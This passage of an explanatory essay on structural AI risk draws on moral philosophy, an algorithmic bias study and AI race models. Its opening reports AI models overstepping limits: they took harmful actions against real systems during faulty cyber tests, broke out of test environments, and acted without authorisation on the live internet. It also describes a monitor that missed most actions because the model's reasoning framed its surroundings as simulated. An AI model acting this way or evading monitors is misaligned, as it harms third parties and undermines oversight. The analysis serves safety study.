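| Claude Mythos 5 | As a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this | It stopped in reruns only when the evidence was unambiguous |
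| Internal research model | As part of a replica of the whole internet | It stopped once it recognised a real system, but continued in most reruns |

The three models responded differently to the same kind of mistake in the test setup, so the setup cannot explain everything. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. But a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would also have done much less harm through the same open connection. The setup and the models' behaviour can therefore both help explain the harm, as the disabled brakes and the operator do in the Uber crash.

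Later experiments support the view that dispositions matter. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident several times. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to predict how they would act in a real system. Outside cybersecurity, in ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment about 60% of the time, while one of its successors almost never did.

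A case outside these four is harder to blame on a faulty setting. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A stricter boundary might still have prevented this, but the testers would have had to withhold access they wanted the model to have.

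Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It reported training two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazier, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

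The model's disposition therefore resulted partly from a decision by the company. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, argue that alignment research pays too little attention to such decisions, including who rates a model's answers and what instructions the raters receive, and to whether the reasons behind them are commercial, professional or political. This weakens the contrast between fixing the model and fixing the organisation, because a company that wants better-behaved models may first have to change how it decides which version to release.

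Leveson's concern with interactions applies to safeguards too. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which was not part of the original tests, would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A developer that had tested the model and the monitor separately could easily have missed this weakness.

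Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard such incidents, including those at OpenAI, as primarily a security problem. They think further investment would do more good in AI control than in alignment. AI control means limiting what agents can do even if they misbehave. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. The Anthropic incidents fit their view well, since isolation would have prevented them. The British case fits less well, because many useful agents will need internet access, and no barrier can remove every opportunity for harm without making them useless.

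### How this differs from structural risk

A sociotechnical failure can have a clear remedy that a single actor could carry out. McDonnell Douglas could have redesigned the DC-10's cargo door after the first accident, and either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the connection. The explanation of each failure involves several people and organisations, but neither is structural by the single-actor test, because one company's decision would have greatly reduced the risk.

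The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 2,000 people, was less structural than it can look. A worker at a chemical plant washed out pipes without a safety disk in place, and water leaked into a tank of toxic chemicals. Leveson argues that if this had not caused the disaster, something else would have, because years of cost-cutting had left the plant without refrigeration and short of staff and maintenance. Replacing the worker would have changed little. But the plant's owner, Union Carbide, could have restored the safety margin, and there is no sign that a competitor would then have caused the same disaster elsewhere.

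In each of the ten firms that stopped training beginners, by contrast, the staff and the model work well together, and an analyst who studied one firm at a time might find nothing wrong. STAMP could still describe the problem if the analyst included a government above the firms. Rival states have no government above them, so the top level of the diagram would be empty.

The single-actor test can also give different results for one incident and for a whole class of incidents. Suppose five laboratories test dangerous models, and each has a 50% chance of an escape this year. If one of them isolates its tests perfectly, it removes its own risk, but the chance of at least one escape falls only from about 97% to 94%. A common standard that cut each laboratory's risk to 5% would lower that chance to about 23%.

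## Structural injustice and responsibility without fault

People have to draft a common standard for laboratories, argue for it and enforce it. It is unclear who is obliged to do that work if no single laboratory could change the total risk much. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) worked on a general version of this problem. She asked what people owe to the victims of a harm they help cause by behaving normally.

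### Sandy's search for a home

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), Young imagines Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to leave her run-down building in the city centre because a developer has bought it to convert into condominiums. She would like to live near the mall, since she spends more than three hours a day commuting, but the few flats there are too expensive. Most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she puts her savings into a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, then learns that she must deposit three months' rent. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

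Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. But Young distinguishes her situation from bad luck, such as being struck by lightning, because a shortage of decent cheap homes is predictable in a city that leaves housing mostly to the market. Renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners produce the shortage together while pursuing ordinary goals. Even Sandy plays a small part. She prefers the suburbs partly because other people do, and as people move there, some city neighbourhoods lose money and become less safe.

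*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as a situation in which social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain power or prosper. The young people the ten firms stopped training fit this definition fairly well, because they lose their way into a trade while the firms save money. The later shortage of experts is a structural risk for anyone who needs the trade. A structural risk need not be unjust in Young's sense, since a nuclear crisis could threaten rich and poor alike.

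### Two models of responsibility

In court and in everyday moral judgment, people mostly use what Young calls the liability model. They look for someone whose voluntary act caused the harm, to blame or punish them or make them pay. She wants to keep this model for landlords who discriminate and bosses who harass their workers. For structural injustice she adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it.

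Young's main example is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and many small factories at the bottom of such supply chains could barely stay in business. Under the liability model, finding one party guilty usually clears the others. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers, both the manager and the thugs are guilty of a crime. She argues that convicting them doesn't release the brands that order the clothes, or the shoppers who buy them, from responsibility for the poor conditions.

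The liability model also treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, whereas the social connection model is used to judge the normal state itself. For example, clothing brands normally give more attention and money to advertising than to factory conditions, and unemployment is normally high where sweatshops open, so even the worst jobs attract applicants.

A court usually deals with something that has ended, such as a robbery, but sweatshops continue, and Young expects two more to open for each one that closes. Her model is therefore mainly forward-looking. She uses history only to understand how the process works.

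Finally, each contributor personally bears part of the responsibility, though nobody can measure how much. One shopper who boycotts a brand will not change conditions in a factory, so people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. These people include the victims, who know the conditions best and have the strongest reason to end them.

Young's unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) suggests four guides to who should do more. People should consider their power over the process that produces the injustice, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning how easily they can act with others. In the clothing trade, the big brands have the most power. Affluent shoppers are privileged and could pay a little more without hardship. The workers have the greatest interest in change, and universities that buy clothes in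 bulk can act together through existing organisations.

*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it. Most participants also benefit from the injustice, help sustain it or could reduce it, which may explain why they seem responsible. A rich person who sews all their own clothes takes no part in the clothing industry but could still pay for factory inspections. If this is right, Young's guides matter more than social connection.

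### Harmless torturers and many hands

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harsher case about small contributions. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and each turn increased the pain imperceptibly. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

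In Parfit's case, each torturer now adds a thousandth of the pain to each of a thousand people, which amounts to as much pain as one torturer inflicted before. The fourth claim from the background section, that no single actor made a noticeable difference, is true of each victim, but it does not excuse any of the torturers. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

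Parfit's torturers know what they are doing, but Sandy's fellow renters mostly do not. Andrea Sangiovanni narrows this gap with a version of Parfit's case that Jude Browne discusses in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). In it, fifty million household light switches also feed a torture machine, and people can disconnect them from it only by rewiring the network together. Sangiovanni argues that anyone who knows they contribute and remains indifferent treats the victim as an inferior. Browne answers that the wiring leads back to a definite set of people, whereas no one can trace Sandy's troubles to particular tenants. This difference matters in court, but it matters less for what people should do next, because in both cases they have to organise.

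In her example of Sandy, Young accepts the first claim, that nobody intended the harm. But she disagrees with people who infer from this that nobody is responsible.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Unlike Parfit's torturers, these officials may each make a large contribution. The problem mostly challenges the third claim, that no single actor could have prevented the harm. If five managers must all approve a product, any of them can stop it, although each may later blame the other four.

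Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in 1996. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The second claim was false there too, since the software was faulty. Clear records and named duties can help with the problem of many hands inside an organisation. They would do little for Sandy, because no organisation runs the housing market.

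### Does failing to help become a fault?

Martha Nussbaum, in the foreword to Young's book, accepts much of the theory but not Young's refusal to blame people. She argues that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and fails to do so in time has done something wrong. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli make a similar point in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Suppose that consumers and executives ignore sweatshops for twenty years while millions suffer. If Young excuses the delay, people have little incentive to act now. If she holds them responsible for it, she moves back towards the liability model.

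Browne replies with the case of Rosa, who rents a house in London because she works there. Her renting adds slightly to housing demand in a city where some people are homeless. She also contributes to thousands of other injustices, and she cannot campaign against them all. If each failure to act were a fault, politics would become impossible. Browne therefore calls the responsibility "imperfect", meaning that people must do something but may choose what. Young similarly holds in her book that citizens may criticise one another for doing too little.

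On this reply, Nussbaum is partly right. If Rosa has time for only three causes out of ten thousand, she is not at fault for leaving out any particular one, but she is at fault if she ignores all of them for twenty years. Her fault would be inaction, and she would still not be guilty of making anyone homeless, which is the part of Young's view worth keeping.

Barry and Ferracioli also think that Young makes liability too narrow by tying it to whether the harm would have happened, or been as bad, without the person's act. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, the law holds both liable although neither could have saved the house by holding back. The example also shows why the single-actor test cannot settle questions of blame, since both arsonists are plainly at fault even though changing the behaviour of only one would not have changed the result.

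### When someone does intend it

In the collection she edited with Browne, Maeve McKeown objects that it is often false that no one intends structural injustice. She distinguishes three kinds. Structural injustice is pure if nobody intended or could foresee it and no one has the capacity to remedy it. It is avoidable if people could foresee it and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit.

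McKeown classes Sandy's problem as an avoidable injustice. The sociologist Matthew Desmond reports that 90% of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice, because multinational clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap and write weak standards for themselves. She doubts that any pure cases exist, though climate change may be one.

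Young agreed that governments and employers can be guilty of particular wrongs, so McKeown's objection does not refute her. She only needs to show that punishing them would leave much of the injustice in place. One landlord who lowers the rent helps a few tenants, but a legislature can change the rules for every landlord. McKeown's objection is therefore strongest for governments, and weaker for firms whose rivals would continue the same practices.

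Bufacchi complains that McKeown uses the word "deliberate" without analysing intention closely enough. A company that fights a higher minimum wage may want only low costs, so that it intends its workers' poverty only obliquely, as a foreseen side effect. McKeown admits that powerful actors rarely get exactly the result they want, because others act too, but thinks they may deserve blame for trying.

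An injustice can also change type as people learn more about it. Browne gives the example of carbon emissions, whose effects most people could not have known about until scientists traced them. After that, people could hold one another morally responsible, and governments could make laws. Something similar happened in 2019 with hospital software.

### Counting spending as need

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

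The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the cutoff score for qualifying, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff.

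The developer had chosen the wrong thing for the software to predict. The software had not malfunctioned in the usual sense, since it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

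By the single-actor test, most of the bias in the score was not structural, because one company could remove it by changing the target. But one company could not remove the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several causes for that gap, including poverty, difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The new score did not address these causes. It also added no places to the programme, so giving one patient a place still meant denying it to another. And it relied on diagnoses, which may be missing for people who seldom see a doctor.

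In McKeown's terms, the remaining bias in such scores is now avoidable. A hospital that buys a cost-based score today without checking it for bias takes a risk that has been public since the 2019 study.

### Beyond fair predictions

The software would have passed a standard check of whether it predicted costs equally well for each group. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues more broadly that researchers usually define fairness by how an algorithm distributes its outputs or errors, so their definitions leave out structural injustice in Young's sense. Kasirzadeh proposes a "responsible algorithmic fairness" that would include it.

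Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, go further and call AI bias a form of structural injustice, using health care as their case. They argue that AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, and that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to reform the structure. By Young's guides, the developer and the insurers would have the most power, and medical associations the most collective ability. However, the definition is broad enough to cover both the developer's choice of target, which one company could correct, and the gap in spending, which no company could.

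Some unfairness remains however a prediction is changed. Suppose the police would rearrest 50 of every 100 defendants in one group and 20 of every 100 in another. A risk score flags 80% of the future arrestees in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are later rearrested. It then wrongly flags 10 of the other 50 people in the first group, or 20%, but only 4 of the other 80 in the second, or 5%. An imperfect score cannot equalise all three rates while the groups' rearrest rates differ. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that this conflict between fairness measures would matter much less without social hierarchies, or if decisions did not make those hierarchies worse.

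*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) uses "structural injustice" more narrowly than Young did, limiting it to patterns that show up in a decision system's own data. An analyst using that definition could find the extra illnesses among Black patients in the hospital's records, but would miss patients who never reached the hospital. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) covers more of the process, including the networks through which people hear of opportunities and the rankings that determine who seems to deserve them.

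Another option is to change what happens after the prediction. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) models such measures. In criminal justice, for example, shorter sentences and more social services would make a high risk score less damaging. Similarly, suppose the hospital wrongly passes over 100 patients a year because of its score, and each spends ten extra days in hospital as a result, a total of 1,000 days. A score with 84% fewer such errors would reduce the total to 160 days. Better ordinary care that cut each patient's extra stay to two days would reduce it to 200 without any change to the software. Both together would reduce it to 32, but the software company can supply only the better score.

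## Models of structural risk

In a race between AI developers, the effect of one company's caution depends on how its rivals respond, whereas better care in one hospital helps its patients whatever other hospitals do. The ten firms' payoffs were a small model of this problem, and researchers have built more detailed ones. Their results often differ, usually because of an assumption that is easy to overlook.

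### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that several later researchers have extended:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
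- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last quantity, *e*, is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1, so if *μ* is large, the most skilled team usually wins and taking fewer precautions helps little.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows both capabilities. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.1. The weaker team could overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the stronger team win gives the weaker team an 80% chance of getting 0.5, which is also worth 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is 20%. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker one would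 gain by overtaking it.

If the stronger team's lead were 0.1 instead of 0.4, its safety level would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80%. In general, the stronger team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. The stronger team would choose 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%. If teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose *μ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 1, both teams would choose complete safety.

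The formulas give these average chances of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

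Lower enmity reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The last two rows are an exception because, when teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is safest. Public knowledge of every team's capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge of one's own, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. However, public knowledge can be safer if enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the second row.

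The same equations can be used for the single-actor test, although Armstrong and colleagues do not use them this way. In the first row, when no team knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team switched to complete safety and the other did not change, the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the careful team would win just one race in eight. But if the other team knew about the switch and chose its best reply, it would raise its safety level to 0.82, since it could now win fairly easily while taking less risk, and the chance of disaster would fall to 12%. In this model, one team's restraint reduces the risk only slightly unless its rival notices and believes it.

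### Luck and secrecy

The team with the higher score always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

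Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners. The earlier warning about openness therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the best score always wins.

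Openness looks better still if competitors can respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm goes past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leader waits for the threshold to rise. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, much as in an assurance game.

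Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to detect that a rival has stopped pacing. An inspection scheme for AI developers would serve this second purpose, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to such a scheme.

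The same model shows a limit to agreements between companies. Suppose racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, while safety advances at half the racing speed, so pacing raises profits by 5%. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms prefer pacing only if that risk is at least 5% a year. At 4%, two firms that trusted each other completely would still race, because they count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else.

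### When a safety advance raises the risk

Robert Trager and co-authors have studied how developers respond when AI becomes safer. Suppose a developer can release a powerful version of its system, which earns 130 because it beats a rival's, or a cautious version, which earns 100. A disaster, which has a 30% chance of happening with the powerful version and a 1% chance with the cautious one, reduces either amount to 0. The powerful version earns 91 on average and the cautious one earns 99, so the developer releases the cautious one.

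Then researchers halve the powerful version's chance of disaster, from 30% to 15%. That version now earns 110.5 on average, so the developer switches to it, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 1% to 15%. If the developer had already been using the powerful version, the same advance would have halved the chance of disaster.

In risk compensation, people take more risk because an activity has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that this effect can weaken or reverse the benefit of a safety advance when competitors are holding back their riskiest technology. Safety research would then help most where developers are already reckless.

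Safety advances probably don't often raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model by Trager and colleagues, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance. A footnote adds that total risk rises above its starting point only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The jump in the example above is large partly because the developer can choose between only two versions. Even so, a forecast that ignores how developers respond will probably overestimate how much safety research reduces risk.

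### Developers that copy success

Evolutionary game theorists model a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better, with occasional mistakes and experiments. They do not assume that players calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an AI race. Some developers in the model always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

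Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of a setback in which they lose everything. If the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way and *s* is 1.5, a developer's average payoff per unit of time, as a share of the prize, is:

| Chance of a setback | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
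| 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

At 60%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a safety rule would help. At 90%, safe developers earn more on average if they meet safe and unsafe developers equally often, so safety spreads through copying, even without a rule. At 20%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and a rule would leave them worse off.

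Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is close, regulation improves welfare only if the probability of disaster from unsafe development is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. A regulator would therefore need to know both the danger and the speed advantage. If the prize is far off, safe developers usually spread without regulation, and under some conditions more risk-taking would improve welfare.

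The main weakness is that welfare here means the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out the public. Han and colleagues also tried setbacks that harm other competitors and got the same results. At 20%, unsafe development gives each developer 0.1 more than safe development, so a safety rule would be worthwhile if the expected harm to outsiders were more than 0.1 per developer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race with 338 people. In each round, two players each chose to move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

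The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose.

In a later look at the data, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so, with about 1.8 times the odds in one analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks. These patterns fit the idea that position matters more than character, but a new experiment is needed to confirm them. An evolutionary model reproduced the overall behaviour best when it included a lot of random choice. With less randomness, it predicted that players would mostly start unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%.

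### Stocks, flows and delays

The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. The method describes a system in terms of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down like the water in a bath, and flows, which are the rates at which they change. Stocks cause delays, just as a full bath takes time to drain. A causal-loop diagram shows the links between quantities as arrows. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces a change, and one with an odd number counteracts it.

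*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes from the economics of races, but its model has three clear stocks. Computing power doubles every six months. Capability grows as laboratories use computing power for research, and better models speed up that research in a reinforcing loop. Safety knowledge grows steadily, and a year's growth reduces the danger of a model at any given capability to about 36% of what it was.

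Gan models a race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories reach the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as inputs. The model calculates the 69 months and the 4%, and both depend heavily on the stock of safety knowledge. In the model, an AI system is about 80 times less dangerous after 69 months of safety research than an equally capable system after 18. This assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate during the longer wait, even though they would have less advanced systems to study.

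Gan separates two reasons laboratories race: they compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it adds. Removing the competition for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. Averaged over both orders of removal, this competition accounts for only 65% of the gap. As with the failures in the Uber crash, there is no single correct way to assign each cause a share.

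The model also lacks a balancing loop that may matter in reality. Each laboratory commits a fixed share of its computing power to research, so it cannot respond to a near miss with a pause like OpenAI's.

### Simulations with language models

An agent-based simulation models many separate decision-makers and records what they do together. Researchers traditionally wrote a rule for each agent, so the results depended on the rules. With language models, researchers can describe a situation and use the model to generate each agent's decision.

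In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave five such agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. The agents fish once a month, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the stock lasts indefinitely. If each tries to take 11, the fish run out in the fourth month. A group survived if its fish lasted a year. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, groups survived less than 54% of the time, and agents that could not talk to each other overfished more. Those models are now several generations old, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

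In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven newer language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race, and added versions with up to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Changing only the labels for the two moves could change what a model did later.

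The language models also had no common strategy. Two models could choose the unsafe move equally often overall but react differently to an opponent or to falling behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave. They are more relevant if companies leave decisions to language models, but a company's behavior might then change when it switches models.

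### Scenarios and expert judgement

Some structural questions involve too many unknowns to model with equations. An analyst can instead list the main uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how many developers lead the field, and give each a few possible values. The analyst then looks for combinations of values that are consistent. Five uncertainties with three values each give 243 combinations. A report can describe only a few of these, so its conclusions depend heavily on which ones the analyst picks.

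Darius and colleagues developed their electricity and welfare scenarios using their Agentology diagrams, which show how AI agents connect and what passes between them. The diagrams make it easier to find questionable steps in a scenario, but they do not estimate how likely those steps are.

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) combined scenarios with a survey in which experts from government and industry rated how likely various conditions were and how much harm they could do. The experts were less certain about a future with one very powerful AI agent than about a future with many interacting systems. Like the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the survey records what informed people believe, but it can't establish whether they are right about how one condition would affect another.

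### Which results hold up

Lower enmity reduces the danger whether or not luck plays a part, while more competitors usually increase it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that spreading the same resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off from reaching artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Total risk also rises with the number of laboratories in Gan's calibrated cases.

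Other conclusions depend on a model's assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is close, if capabilities are public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a hostile competitor with a fair chance of winning takes more risks while it is behind, so the danger can fall if it catches up. Anyone advising whether to help or hinder the second-placed country would therefore need good evidence of how hostile and skilled that country is.

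Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them assume that safety slows a developer down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) treats the strength of this trade-off as a variable. At a value of 0.5, a 10% rise in performance lowers safety by about 5% unless the developer spends more on safety (a kind of safety tax). But the paper points out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both safe and good at driving. A careless company may therefore lose the race if customers can judge safety.

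Historical cases provide some evidence, though researchers can fit them to a model too easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private information, which can lead a state to take risks because it wrongly thinks it is far behind. They count Soviet missile strength as private information because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about it in public but offered no proof. By 1961 the United States was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In a stricter test, researchers would classify a set of races by enmity, decisiveness and openness before examining how much risk the competitors took.

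In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race. To test this prediction, researchers would need to know how much computing power each company gave to capability research before and after signing, and how long it kept its most advanced models internal before release.

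The same records could show how companies respond to a rival's restraint. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, the others slow down by less, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, a team becomes much more careful if it can see that the other has done so. OpenAI's pause may have been too short to distinguish between these predictions. A longer pause by one large developer would be a better test if its rivals let someone measure what they did during it.

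## Is structural risk too vague to test?

Observing how rivals respond to a pause tests a theory only if someone has said beforehand which response would count against it. Writers on structural risk seldom specify this, which is one reason critics call the idea vague.

### Does the category exclude anything?

Incentives, rules or dependencies contribute to almost every harm, so a category for harms with structural causes may include nearly all harms. Krueger, for example, calls most existential risk from AI structural. He sees structural causes even in Eliezer Yudkowsky's doom scenarios, because the teams that build the deadly system are racing and cut corners.

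EU law has a similar problem. In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Griffin (2025) calls the scope of the Digital Services Act's duties "incredibly broad". Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" concept, which gives regulators little guidance.

However, a cause that is always present can still matter much more in some cases than in others. Every fire needs oxygen, so investigators rarely mention it, but they did in 1967 after three astronauts died in an Apollo cabin full of pure oxygen. Similarly, all AI developers have some incentive to hurry, but researchers can still compare those under strong competition with those under weak competition.

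The single-actor test also excludes many cases, including the Uber crash, the DC-10's cargo door and most of the bias in the hospital software, because one company could have removed most of the risk in each. The vagueness objection therefore succeeds against calling a harm structural merely because incentives contributed, but not against the narrower category. Krueger could probably accept this, because his main complaint is that people treat accident and misuse as the only two options.

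### Calm, crisis and hidden erosion

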